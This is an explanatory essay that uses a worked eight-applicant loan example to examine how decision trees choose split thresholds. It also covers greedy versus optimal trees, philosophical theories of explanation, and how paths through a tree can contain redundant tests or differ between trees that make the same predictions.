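# What decision-tree thresholds explain, and how interpretable models can mislead

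## How a decision tree gets its thresholds

A decision tree predicts an outcome by putting each case through a short series of tests. Analysts use trees mostly on data that fit in a table, such as loan applications, patient records or court files. Each test compares one input with one number, for example by checking whether an applicant's income is at most 34.5 thousand. Depending on the result, the case goes left or right, to another test or to a final prediction. Trees have a reputation as the machine-learning model that people can read, since anyone who can compare two numbers can follow a case from top to bottom.

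A learning program finds the 34.5 by searching past cases for the comparison that best separates their known outcomes. So a reader can know exactly what the rule is and still not know why it contains that number, or whether the number means anything outside the model. How much such a number can explain depends a good deal on how the program found it.

### Splits, leaves and impurity

The past cases used to build a tree are called the training data. Each test in the tree is a split, which compares one input with a number called the threshold. The end points are leaves, and the sequence of tests from the top of the tree to a leaf is a path. *Decision Trees*, the user guide to the tree software in the popular free programming library scikit-learn, gives a small example that distinguishes three species of iris. The first split sends flowers with petals at most 0.80 cm wide to a leaf for the first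 species. Wider petals go to a second split at 1.75 cm, with a leaf on either side for the other two species. A flower with a petal 1.9 cm wide therefore takes a path of two tests.

Each leaf predicts the most common outcome among the training cases that ended up in it. The software can also report each outcome's share of those cases as a probability. If three of the four training cases in a leaf defaulted, every new case that lands there gets a 75% probability of default.

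To choose between possible splits, the program needs a measure of how mixed a group is. The usual one is Gini impurity:

Gini impurity = 1 − (sum of the squared class shares)

A group's impurity is the chance that two random draws from it, with replacement, have different outcomes. It is 0 for a group with only one outcome and 0.5 for an even mix of two. A split's score is the average impurity of the two groups it produces, weighted by the number of cases in each, and a lower score is better.

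### Eight loan applicants

In this example, eight past applicants have incomes, in thousands, of 20, 24, 29, 31, 38, 43, 52 and 60. Those at 20, 24 and 31 defaulted, and the other five repaid. Before any split, the class shares are 3/8 and 5/8, so the impurity is 1 − (3/8)² − (5/8)² ≈ 0.469.

*Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* describes how C4.5, a classic tree-learning program by Ross Quinlan, chooses a threshold. To split on income, the program sorts the cases by income, takes the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring values as a candidate threshold, scores every candidate and keeps the best. Eight distinct incomes give seven candidates.

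| Threshold | At or below it | Above it | Impurity after the split | Training errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 defaulted | 2 defaulted, 5 repaid | 0.357 | 2 |
| 26.5 | 2 defaulted | 1 defaulted, 5 repaid | 0.208 | 1 |
| 30 | 2 defaulted, 1 repaid | 1 defaulted, 4 repaid | 0.367 | 2 |
| 34.5 | 3 defaulted, 1 repaid | 4 repaid | 0.1875 | 1 |
| 40.5 | 3 defaulted, 2 repaid | 3 repaid | 0.300 | 2 |
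| 47.5 | 3 defaulted, 3 repaid | 2 repaid | 0.375 | 3 |
| 56 | 3 defaulted, 4 repaid | 1 repaid | 0.429 | 3 |

The best threshold lies between 31 and 38. The lower group has an impurity of 1 − (3/4)² − (1/4)² = 0.375, the upper group has an impurity of 0, and each holds half the cases, so the weighted average is 0.1875. The next best threshold, between 24 and 29, scores 0.208. For four of the candidates (22, 40.5, 47.5 and 56), the applicants on either side had the same outcome, and according to the C4.5 paper, a threshold in such a place cannot have the best score.

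The result is a stump, a tree with a single split. If the lender refuses everyone the stump predicts will default, it refuses applicants with incomes of at most 34.5 thousand and lends to everyone else. The stump's only training error is the applicant with an income of 29 thousand, who repaid.

If the applicant at 31 had repaid, the program would report a threshold of 26.5, which would separate the two outcomes perfectly, with an impurity of 0. That one repayment would move the threshold by 8 thousand. Eight cases are very few, but in real data, too, splits on quite different inputs can be nearly tied for the same place in the tree. *Penalized Split Criteria for Interpretable Trees* (Goldstein and Buja, 2013) quotes the 1984 book that introduced CART, the best-known tree-learning method, as saying that with noisy data the choice between competing splits is "almost random".

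### Anywhere from 31 to just below 38

The search determines only which two applicants the threshold falls between. Every threshold from 31 up to just below 38 puts the same four people on each side, so all of them score exactly 0.1875. The training data give no reason to prefer 34.5 to 32 or 37.

The choice of threshold makes no difference for the eight people in the data, but it can change the result for a new applicant. Someone who earns 33 thousand is refused a loan at a threshold of 34.5 but gets one at a threshold of 32. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) notes that equivalent thresholds may give different results on new cases, and describes the midpoint as a "compromise". The source code of scikit-learn (2026) calculates the midpoint as half of the lower value plus half of the upper one, so 31 and 38 give 34.5.

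Other software has had other conventions. Galili and Meilijson (2016), in *Splitting matters*, surveyed packages for the statistical language R and found three. Some, including rpart and randomForest, used the midpoint. Others, including C50, xgboost and ranger, drew the line at the lower of the two neighbouring values, and evtree drew it at the upper one. On the loan data, the packages in the second group would have approved everyone above 31, while evtree would have approved only people who earn 38 or more. An applicant at 33 gets a different answer from rpart and from ranger, on the same data and with the same split. (The survey covers versions from 2015 and 2016, and some packages may have changed since.)

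Even the midpoint depends on the scale used to record income. If the lender records the logarithm of income, the midpoint between the two neighbours corresponds to about 34.3 thousand, and an applicant who earns 34.4 thousand switches from refusal to approval. Galili and Meilijson show that transforming an input in this way can change a tree's predictions for new cases near the threshold, although textbooks often state that it does not.

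The placement of the threshold within the gap matters more when the gap is wide, which tends to happen when the program has few cases to work with. Galili and Meilijson calculated error rates for an idealised problem with one sharp boundary and evenly spread inputs. With 10 training cases, the lower-value convention misclassified up to 9% of new cases and the midpoint about 4%. With 100 cases, the figures fell to about 0.9% and 0.4%. They sensibly recommend the midpoint. But splits deep in a large tree often rest on a handful of cases, so the problem can remain even when the whole data set is large.

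### Growing, pruning and optimal trees

Most tree programs repeat the same search on each of the two groups, then on the groups within those, until the groups are pure or the tree reaches a size limit. This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best available split at each step and never revisits it. On the loan data, the upper group is already pure. The lower group gets a second split at 26.5, and a third split at 30 separates the applicants at 29 and 31. The full tree has four leaves and makes no training errors. It also approves people who earn 28 thousand and refuses people who earn 32 thousand, which is hard to justify as a lending rule.

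That is overfitting, because the tree has fitted chance details of eight particular histories. One remedy is pruning, which removes branches after the tree has grown. In the version that scikit-learn describes, the program adds a fixed penalty for every leaf to the tree's total impurity, and it removes branches that reduce impurity by less than the penalty for their extra leaves. The two lower splits in the loan tree together reduce impurity by 0.1875 and add two leaves, so they are removed once the penalty exceeds about 0.094 per leaf. The split at 34.5 reduces impurity by 0.281 and adds one leaf. Any penalty between those two figures therefore prunes the tree back to the stump. Pruning does not move the thresholds of the splits that remain.

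A greedy program can miss good trees because a split that scores poorly alone may work very well in combination with others. Optimal-tree algorithms address this by scoring whole trees instead of single splits. For the eight applicants, with at most two tests on any path, the greedy tree keeps 34.5 at the top, adds 26.5 below it, and leaves the applicants at 29 and 31 in the same leaf, so it must misclassify one of them. The best tree under the same limit starts at 30, uses 26.5 and 34.5 on the second level, one on each side, and makes no errors. The threshold a reader would see first in this tree, 30, ranked fifth out of seven in the table above.

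The choice of score matters as much as the search method. Optimal-tree algorithms usually count training errors instead of measuring impurity, and when only one split is allowed, the thresholds 26.5 and 34.5 tie at one error each. Greedy programs avoid the error count for roughly this reason. Goldstein and Buja give an example with 100 cases, 70 of class A and 30 of class B, and two candidate splits that both leave 25 errors. One split isolates 45 cases of A with no B, which makes it the better start because that group needs no further splitting. The two splits tie on errors, but this one has lower Gini impurity (0.273 against 0.360).

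So for the same eight people, the best first threshold is 34.5 by Gini impurity, either 26.5 or 34.5 by errors with one split, and 30 by errors with two levels. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that counts errors and adds a penalty for each leaf. On the loan data, the four-leaf tree scores best if the penalty is less than half an error per leaf; a stump scores best if it is between half an error and two errors; above two errors, the best tree has no threshold. A person sets the penalty, or tunes it by checking predictions on cases held back from training.

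Finding the best tree of a limited size is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large problem. Researchers long settled for greedy methods because there are so many possible trees to search. With just 20 yes-or-no inputs there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of up to four levels, according to a count that Heile and colleagues cite, and a single numerical input can offer thousands of candidate thresholds. Better algorithms have made it practical to find the best tree for some data sets. Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025), in *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, avoid most of the search by using the fact that if moving a threshold shifts only three cases from one side to the other, the error count can improve by at most three. If a threshold gives far too many errors, their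 method can therefore rule out nearby thresholds too. Their program found provably optimal four-level trees within four hours on 12 of 16 data sets, and its three-level trees were on average 5% more accurate on new cases than CART's.

*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) is probably the fairest comparison of the two approaches, covering 109 real data sets. Optimal trees were on average smaller and more accurate. Greedy trees without a depth limit could match or beat their accuracy, but only by growing much larger, which is a drawback if people need to read them. The study also found no support for the old concern that optimal trees overfit more, provided that the user tunes their size properly.

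Greedy growth, pruning and optimal search all keep the splits that score best on the training data. None of them checks whether anything about repayment changes at 34.5 thousand.

### Why trees became the standard interpretable model

Statisticians were growing trees by repeated splitting as early as 1963, and CART and C4.5 made the method routine in the 1980s and 1990s. An interpretable model is one whose own working form is meant for people to read and follow. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, a philosophical study of what makes simple models understandable, attributes the interpretability of trees to two features. A tree divides the range of possible inputs into regions that are easy to describe, and it reaches each prediction through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. Räz adds that this holds only for small trees. A tree of unlimited size can reproduce any finite data set perfectly, but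 nobody can understand the result.

Leo Breiman, one of the creators of CART, wrote the often-quoted line "On interpretability, trees rate an A+" (Breiman, 2001), but he gave trees only a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) trace trees' reputation for interpretability at least as far back as that A+, though they go on to dispute it. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, disputes the B, objecting that Breiman graded CART but treated the grade as a property of trees in general, when a better tree might have existed that CART could not find. That objection seems right, given the results on optimal trees.

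Breiman supported the A+ with a story from the late 1970s, when he analysed delays in criminal cases in Colorado and showed a large tree to an audience of the state's judges. One split separated out District N, where cases took longer than elsewhere. Breiman didn't comment on it, but on the way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge had read the tree quickly and correctly, and Breiman gave trees the A+ for being this easy to read. But the data recorded only that cases in District N took longer, and the judge added the claim that people there were dragging their feet.

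Scientists now deliberately draw explanations from splits. In *SeqMaestro*, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) fit trees and other readable models to DNA and RNA sequences and treat the results, including the thresholds, as hypotheses about biology. They refit the models on random subsamples to see which inputs are selected repeatedly, and they compare the findings with independent experiments where these exist.

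## What a threshold could explain

The lender with the one-split tree refuses a loan to an applicant who earns 33 thousand. When asked why, the lender answers that the applicant's income is at most 34.5 thousand. The answer is true, and it states the model's entire rule. Whether it is a good explanation depends on what the applicant wanted to know.

### Four questions about one refusal

The applicant might have meant any of these:

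1. Why did the model refuse this applicant?
2. Why does the model contain the number 34.5?
3. Why do people with lower incomes default more often?
4. Why is it right to refuse this applicant?

The tree fully explains why the lender refused this applicant. An income of 33 thousand fails the test, the leaf on that side predicts default, and the lender refuses everyone in that leaf.

None of this explains why the threshold is 34.5. The program found that number by searching through eight past loans, but every applicant would get the same result if a manager had typed it in because it was last year's figure.

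The history of that search doesn't explain why low earners default. Low income might lead to missed payments directly, because one broken boiler uses up everything a household has left at the end of the month. Or insecure jobs might cause both the low incomes and the missed payments, in which case a small raise without a secure contract would do little to prevent missed payments. Both explanations fit the same eight records, so both lead to a threshold of 34.5. Lipton (2018) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a model trained to predict learns associations, and that an unobserved cause may always be responsible for both of the things it associates. If the only orange objects in a set of pictures are basketballs, a program can learn to label everything orange a basketball and still score well on new pictures from the same source.

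Even if economists settled why low earners default, a lender would still have to decide whom to refuse. A bank that loses 500 on each default and earns 100 on each repaid loan loses money on average when it lends to people whose risk of default is above one in six, while a public fund for poor borrowers might accept a much higher risk. The bank and the fund could agree on every fact about income and default and still treat the same applicant differently.

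Philosophers of action distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which make the act right. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) apply the distinction to algorithms. They imagine a simple, fully transparent program that shares out donor organs by sensible criteria, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Reading the rule about the car gives people a reason to trust the program less.

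### Understanding a model and understanding the world

Several philosophers and computer scientists have drawn similar, though not identical, distinctions. Räz separates understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model. Understanding of the loan tree means knowing what it will output for any income, while understanding with it means learning something about borrowers. Räz's analysis of why trees are readable concerns only the model. It deliberately sets aside whether the model represents the world correctly, as well as the tendency of trees to change when the training data change slightly. Räz's conclusion that small trees are highly interpretable therefore doesn't support the idea that their thresholds mark anything real.

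Rudin, whose case for interpretable models is probably the best known, notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that "explanation" in this field means an understanding of how a model works, not how the world works, and calls the term misleading.

Scholars disagree about how much the two kinds of understanding depend on each other. Räz reports that Sullivan (2022) thinks researchers already understand machine-learning models well enough to learn about the world from them, and that Räz and Beisbart have challenged this. The dispute hardly arises for a stump, because we already understand the model fully and the question about borrowers is still as open as before.

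Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies a scheme from David Marr's work in cognitive science to a loan-risk system much like the one here. A what-question is about which output the system produces for each input. A how-question is about the process that turns the input into the output. A why-question is about what the system's behaviour corresponds to in the world, and answering it requires showing that the model's rule matches a regularity outside the model. Zednik describes this as "looking out" instead of looking inside. The clerk who enters the data mostly needs to know what the system does, while loan applicants and regulators, on Zednik's account, ask why-questions.

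Zednik illustrates the difference with a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. A stump could make the same mistake with a single threshold on brightness, but anyone could see that it was using brightness. This is an advantage of readable models, because a reader who knows exactly what the rule is can start asking whether it makes sense.

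Still, a correlation is enough to answer Zednik's why-question. If lower incomes do go with more defaults among the lender's customers, the model matches a regularity, and that is enough. The applicant might also ask why that regularity exists, but Zednik's question doesn't cover that.

Lipton's article divides transparency into three kinds, and the stump has all three. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and the stump's calculation is a single comparison. Lipton points out that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A model is decomposable if every part has an intuitive meaning; Lipton's example is a tree node that stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model is algorithmically transparent if a person can understand the learning procedure, and with only seven candidate thresholds,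 a patient reader can repeat the search by hand and see where 34.5 comes from. A model could hardly be more transparent than the stump, but the applicant still doesn't know why low earners default or whether the refusal was right.

### Testing 34.5 against theories of explanation

Philosophers of science have spent decades on what makes something an explanation, and their theories give quite different verdicts on a threshold.

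Modern discussion begins with the view that to explain an event is to derive it from laws, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the view its classic statement. Their opening example is a thermometer plunged into hot water, whose mercury first drops and then rises. The glass warms and expands first, which makes more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. The laws of expansion and the facts about this thermometer together imply the drop and the rise. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for such an explanation:

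- The description of the event must follow logically from the premises.
- The premises must include general laws, and the derivation must need them.
- Observation or experiment must be able to test the premises, at least in principle.
- The premises must be true.

The explanation of the refusal fits this standard well. The lender's software refuses everyone with an income of at most 34.5 thousand, and this applicant earns 33 thousand, so the software refuses this applicant. The premises are true and testable, and the conclusion follows. Hempel and Oppenheim also allow explanations of local regularities, which is a reply to the objection that a rule in one lender's software, lasting only until somebody retrains the model, is hardly a law. They derive Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the Earth. The lender's rule similarly follows from the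 search procedure together with eight loan histories.

Default is harder to explain. The premise "everyone with an income of at most 34.5 thousand defaults" is false, because the applicant at 29 thousand repaid. The weaker premise that low earners often default doesn't imply that any particular one will. Hempel and Oppenheim discuss a similar case, in which a car overturns "because" a tyre blew out. This account is incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone. They write that some incomplete explanations at best indicate a correlation and a direction for further research, which fairly describes what a learned threshold offers a scientist.

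Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, gave a separate account of explanations that rest on statistical laws. By Salmon's summary, Hempel held that a good statistical explanation makes the event highly probable, and the higher the probability the better. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, replaced high probability with statistical relevance. A factor is relevant if it changes the probability of the event, even if that probability stays low. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Salmon's work, gives the example of a man who takes birth-control pills and doesn't get pregnant. This outcome was practically certain, and it follows from a true generalisation about men who take the pill. But the pills made no difference, so on Salmon's theory they explain nothing. Shalizi describes the theory as sorting cases into "homogeneous" cells, within which no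 relevant differences remain.

Of the theories discussed here, Salmon's gives the most support to treating thresholds as explanations, because the statistical relevance it requires closely matches what a tree finds. A split lowers Gini impurity exactly when the two groups it creates have different default rates, so a program that searches for splits that lower impurity is searching for statistical relevance in the training data. The split at 34.5 thousand, for example, separates a group in which 3 in 4 defaulted from one in which nobody did.

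Even so, the stump falls short of it, because the lower group isn't homogeneous. Both applicants below 26.5 thousand defaulted, but only one of the group's other two did. If risk changes gradually with income, no finite tree can have homogeneous leaves. The stump also treats 34 and 35 thousand as different and 20 and 34 thousand as the same. The lender would need default rates at 34 and 35 thousand to show that the difference between them is relevant, and the training data include no one at those incomes.

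In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different, and that the relation it describes must still hold when someone intervenes on those factors. The threshold lets a reader answer such what-if questions about the model very well. At 34.4 thousand the output is no, and at 34.6 thousand it is yes. Räz mentions a related test, by which a person understands a model to the extent that they can work out what it would do in other circumstances. But one threshold has limited reach. Räz observes that a linear model behaves the same way everywhere, whereas a reader can't infer a tree's behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another.

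If the applicant's income actually rose from 34 to 35 thousand, the lender's answer would change, but we can't tell from the tree whether the applicant would become more likely to repay. Lipton describes how one can change without the other in real credit scoring. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio, which is an input to the model, by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, even though they still owe the same amount.

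In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch proposes a stricter test: a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. He contrasts the Greek myth that winter comes because a goddess grieves for her daughter with the explanation that winter comes because the Earth's axis is tilted. A storyteller could replace the goddess or her motive and still get winter. The details of the tilt can't be changed so freely, because they also determine when each hemisphere has winter.

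By this test, 34.5 does badly as an explanation of default, since other numbers in the same gap fit the eight loans equally well. More data would narrow the gap, but Deutsch's test concerns accounts of *why* something happens, and a precise number isn't one. A tree that predicts skidding accidents from road temperature might learn a threshold near 0 °C. That threshold has an excellent explanation: water freezes below it, and moving it to 5 °C would contradict a great deal of physics. But the explanation comes from the physics, and someone who had only the tree wouldn't have it.

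### The sceptical argument

These verdicts suggest an argument against treating thresholds as explanations:

1. To explain a decision by a threshold is to say why it matters which side of the line a case falls on.
2. The threshold is where it is because that value scored best on the training data.
3. Scoring best does not show that anything changes at that value.
4. So someone who cites the threshold has not said why the side matters.

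Together with the first premise, the conclusion implies that the lender hasn't explained the refusal at all.

The second premise is, if anything, generous, because the score settled only the gap and a software convention picked the number within it.

The third can be checked with a simple case. Suppose the risk of default falls steadily, by two percentage points for each extra thousand of income, from 80% at 20 thousand to zero at 60 thousand. The real relation has no change point between those incomes, meaning no value at which it jumps or bends abruptly. The search still returns a threshold, which is 40 thousand if there are many past applicants spread evenly over that range. With applicants spread this way and risk falling in a straight line, the gap between the average risks of the two groups is the same wherever the cut goes, so the cut that divides the applicants most evenly gets the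 best score. If the applicants are instead spread evenly between 20 and 50 thousand, the search returns 35 thousand, even though the relation between income and risk is the same. A person who earns 37 thousand has a 46% risk of default in both cases, but the first tree refuses them and the second accepts them, only because the past applicants were different.

A best-scoring threshold may fall at a real change, as with the icy road, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether it does.

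The argument depends largely on what "matters" means. Which side of the line an income falls on can matter to the model's output or to whether people repay. If the first premise is about the output, it is plausible, but the conclusion is false, because the side matters only in that the software compares incomes with 34.5, and the lender has said so. If the premise is about repayment, the conclusion follows, but it is no longer obvious that every explanation of a decision has to meet the demand.

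### Replies

Defenders of readable models can therefore reply that the first premise is too demanding, because they set out to explain the model, and a complete account of its rule does that. This reply seems correct. It matches what Räz and Rudin say they mean, and knowing exactly which rule decided a case matters. But the lender's "because" then gives no information about borrowers. People will be tempted to think it does, much as the Colorado judge heard a reason for the delays in District N.

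A second reply is that the split carries statistical information even though nothing need change at 34.5 thousand. Low earners in the data did default more often, and an applicant who learns this has learned something relevant in Salmon's sense. That is also true, but it depends little on the exact threshold, because the lower group has the higher default rate at all seven candidate thresholds. A cut at 22 thousand gives 100% below and 29% above, and a cut at 56 thousand gives 43% and 0%. A sceptic can therefore accept that low earners default more and still doubt the choice of 34.5 thousand. The figures of 75% and 0% at 34.5 thousand also probably exaggerate the difference, because the program chose that cut for how well it separated these eight people.

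Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, would question why a threshold needs to explain anything. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that it is often a means to something else, such as justification or avoiding discrimination. People who treat interpretability as the goal may overlook other ways to achieve those ends. An auditor who suspects discrimination, for instance, can compare refusal rates between groups without reading the model. Pedeferri's 2021 summary of the paper highlights a related point, that the causal story behind an output need not justify it. A person who explains an answer by describing which neurons fired has given a cause but missed the point of the question. Krishnan mainly has neural networks in mind, but a readable path through a tree is also a causal story, so it need not justify the output either.

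Räz agrees that interpretability is not a single thing but denies that this makes the idea useless. Mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods, yet they can still check whether a given proof works. Likewise, people understand linear models and trees in different ways, and we can say clearly what they have understood in each case. Räz also thinks interpretability is worth pursuing for its own sake, partly because nobody can work out why a model behaves as it does without first knowing what it does. That last point seems right, at least for the loan applicant, who can't ask whether 34.5 makes sense until someone reveals the number.

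Krishnan's advice to start from the purpose is still useful, and Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, applies it to medicine. Doctors rely on drugs and scanners whose workings they don't fully understand, so Grote asks which purposes an opaque model obstructs. One such purpose is deciding when to overrule the model, which is hard for a doctor who can't tell whether its inputs make medical sense.

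In lending, one purpose of an explanation is to catch errors. If the bank has typed an income of 43 thousand as 33, the applicant needs only the rule and the figure the bank used to spot the mistake. An applicant who wants to become a safer borrower needs to know why people default, and the threshold of 34.5 is almost no help with that.

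## Whether the path through a tree explains a prediction

The most modest claim for a readable tree is that the path through it explains the model's output, even if it leaves questions about borrowers unanswered. This is true of the stump, because its single test determines the prediction. In a larger tree, a case goes through several tests before reaching its leaf, and some of them may have made no difference to the prediction.

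### Rudin's argument

*Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), an early version of the article discussed above, bases its case against black boxes on this claim. A black box here is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. The usual remedy is to fit a simpler model that imitates the black box and offer it as the explanation. Rudin objects that the simpler model can't match the black box in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the people who receive the explanations can't tell which.

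A model can closely match another model's predictions and still give a false explanation of them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, without using race. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well by using race. Its explanation would then be that someone was rated high-risk for being black, which would be false of the original model. Interpretable models, by contrast, "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes".

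This would matter little if readable models predicted badly. Rudin denies that they generally do on data with meaningful inputs, and gives the example of a short list of rules from a program called CORELS. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs. It checks three rules in order and predicts an arrest within two years for:

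1. men aged 18 to 20;
2. people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
3. anyone with more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. A list like this is a lopsided tree, and a path through it can include facts that don't affect the prediction. A man of 40 with five prior offences fails the first two rules because of his age and meets the third, so his path includes the fact that he is over 23. But his age doesn't affect the prediction, because the list predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences.

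### Tests that make no difference

Suppose the lender now approves only applicants who earn more than 34.5 thousand and have been in their job for at least two years. The tree checks income first. An applicant who earns 50 thousand and has been in their job for one year follows this path: income above 34.5 thousand, less than two years in the job, refuse. Every step is true, but it is odd to include the first in a reason for refusal, because the tree would have refused this applicant at any income.

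An abductive explanation leaves such steps out. *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees* (Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a minimal set of facts about a case that guarantees the model's decision whatever values the other inputs take. The set is minimal if removing any one fact would break the guarantee. For this applicant, the set contains only the short time in the job.

A program can find an abductive explanation by trying to drop the inputs on the path one at a time. First it lets income take any value and checks whether the applicant could now reach a leaf with a different prediction. The only leaf that approves anyone requires two years in the job, which this applicant doesn't have, so income can be dropped. When the program lets time in the job vary too, the applicant could reach that leaf, so time in the job must be kept. Each check takes one pass through the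 tree, so the method is fast. None of the inputs left at the end can be dropped, but a different set might be shorter, and Carbonnel and colleagues note that finding the shortest one is NP-hard.

Some cases have several abductive explanations. For an applicant who earns 33 thousand and started work a year ago, either the income or the short time in the job alone guarantees refusal. The path includes only income, because it ends at the first failed test. If this applicant got a raise to 36 thousand and applied again the next day, the lender would still refuse.

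### How common redundancy is

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, looked for unnecessary inputs in trees grown from 67 public data sets. They call a path redundant if it tests at least one input that can be left out of an abductive explanation. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in trees from Interpretable AI, a tool designed to produce interpretable trees, and 46.9% in trees from an older program called ITI.

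The share of a tree's paths that are redundant can differ a good deal from the share of possible inputs those paths cover. In the Interpretable AI tree for a spam data set, 37% of paths were redundant, but they covered only 12% of possible inputs. In the tree for a lending data set, 73% of paths were redundant, and they covered 80% of possible inputs. On average, a quarter of the features on those lending paths made no difference to the prediction.

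Redundant paths also occur in optimal sparse trees, which are built by algorithms designed to limit their size. Izza and colleagues found that 55% to 75% of paths were redundant in published examples of these trees. The examples have only five to nine leaves each, so these percentages are based on very few paths. However, Rudin recommends this kind of tree and helped develop the algorithms that build it.

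For some rules, no tree can avoid redundant tests. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. A tree that applies this rule correctly has to check the signs one after another. An applicant whose only warning sign is checked last goes through all ten tests, although that sign alone guaranteed refusal. Izza and colleagues prove that, for any number of inputs, a path can be longer than necessary by a factor equal to that number.

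A redundant test can also hide a fault. In a 2023 summary of their work, Izza and colleagues examine a published tree for diagnosing the most severe form of meningitis without invasive tests. One path checks the patient's age, then petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin), a stiff neck and vomiting, and finally an input called "zone", before predicting the disease. The three symptoms make no difference, because the tree predicts severe meningitis for every patient over five whose zone is 0, including patients with no symptoms. A doctor who read only the path would see three sensible checks and could easily assume that the diagnosis depended on them.

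### Different trees for the same rule

The order of the tests can also mislead. In the loan example, the full greedy tree splits first at 34.5 thousand and the optimal tree at 30 thousand. But both predict default up to 26.5 thousand, repayment from 26.5 to 30, default from 30 to 34.5, and repayment above 34.5. The trees make the same prediction for every income, so the threshold at the top reflects only how the program arranged the tests.

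McTavish, Boner and colleagues, including Rudin, call such trees predictively equivalent in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025). Their basic example is a rule that requires two conditions, like the lender's rule about income and time in the job. A tree can check either condition first without changing any decision, but the order changes the path. For the applicant who earns 33 thousand and started work a year ago, the reason on the path is income in one tree and time in the job in the other.

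The order of the tests also changes some measures of how important each input is. An input's Gini importance is the total reduction in impurity from its splits. Suppose half of all applicants meet each of the lender's two conditions, independently, and those who meet both repay while the rest do not. A quarter repay, so the impurity starts at 0.375. The first test reduces the average impurity to 0.25, and the second reduces it to 0. Whichever input is tested second therefore scores twice as high as the other. In a simulation with ten relevant inputs and two irrelevant ones, McTavish and colleagues found that one of the relevant inputs could score close to zero.

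To see how common equivalent trees are, they listed every tree of up to three levels that scored within 0.02 of the best. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, and many of its trees predict differently from one another. The table gives averages over five portions of each data set.

| Data set | Near-best trees | Without pointless final splits | Different rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
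| Use of coupons | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Much of the duplication is trivial because it comes from final splits that give the same prediction on both sides. Without those splits, there are still about two trees for every rule.

McTavish and colleagues remove the order by turning each tree into a short logical formula. The lender's formula approves anyone who meets both conditions and refuses anyone who fails either. The formula also works better when data are missing. If an applicant's income is missing, a person following the tree can't get past the first test, even when the applicant's short time in the job is already enough for a refusal. When the researchers randomly deleted half of all input values in four data sets, the formulas could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as the paths could.

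In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) point out two weaknesses in this method. For some trees, the time and memory needed to find the shortest formula grow exponentially with the size of the tree. And a rule can have several equally short formulas, so software that chooses among them inconsistently may report equivalent trees as different. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev replace the method with algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially. A fast test is possible because a program can check every pair of leaves, one from each tree. The trees are equivalent unless some case could reach both leaves of a pair with different predictions.

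The counts in the table are probably reliable. Three-level trees are too small for the exponential growth to matter much, and an error of the second kind would mean there are even fewer different rules than the table shows.

### What an explanation rules out

An explanation can be true and still tell people nothing new. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a person learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They consider all the models that might have made the prediction. Roughly, they call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that those models could have made on other cases. "The model refused you because it refused you" is faithful but uninformative, because it rules out no such pattern.

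One of their first examples concerns gradient explanations, which report how quickly a model's output changes when an input changes slightly. In a tree, the gradient is zero everywhere except at a threshold, where it is undefined. If the original one-split lender moves its threshold from 34.5 to 36 thousand, the gradient explanation for an applicant who earns exactly 34.5 thousand changes from "undefined" to "zero". The lender still refuses the applicant, and its predictions for the eight past applicants stay the same, because both thresholds fall in the same gap between their incomes. Günther and colleagues prove that such a shift exists for any finite sample, so the gradient gives no information about a tree's predictions on other cases.

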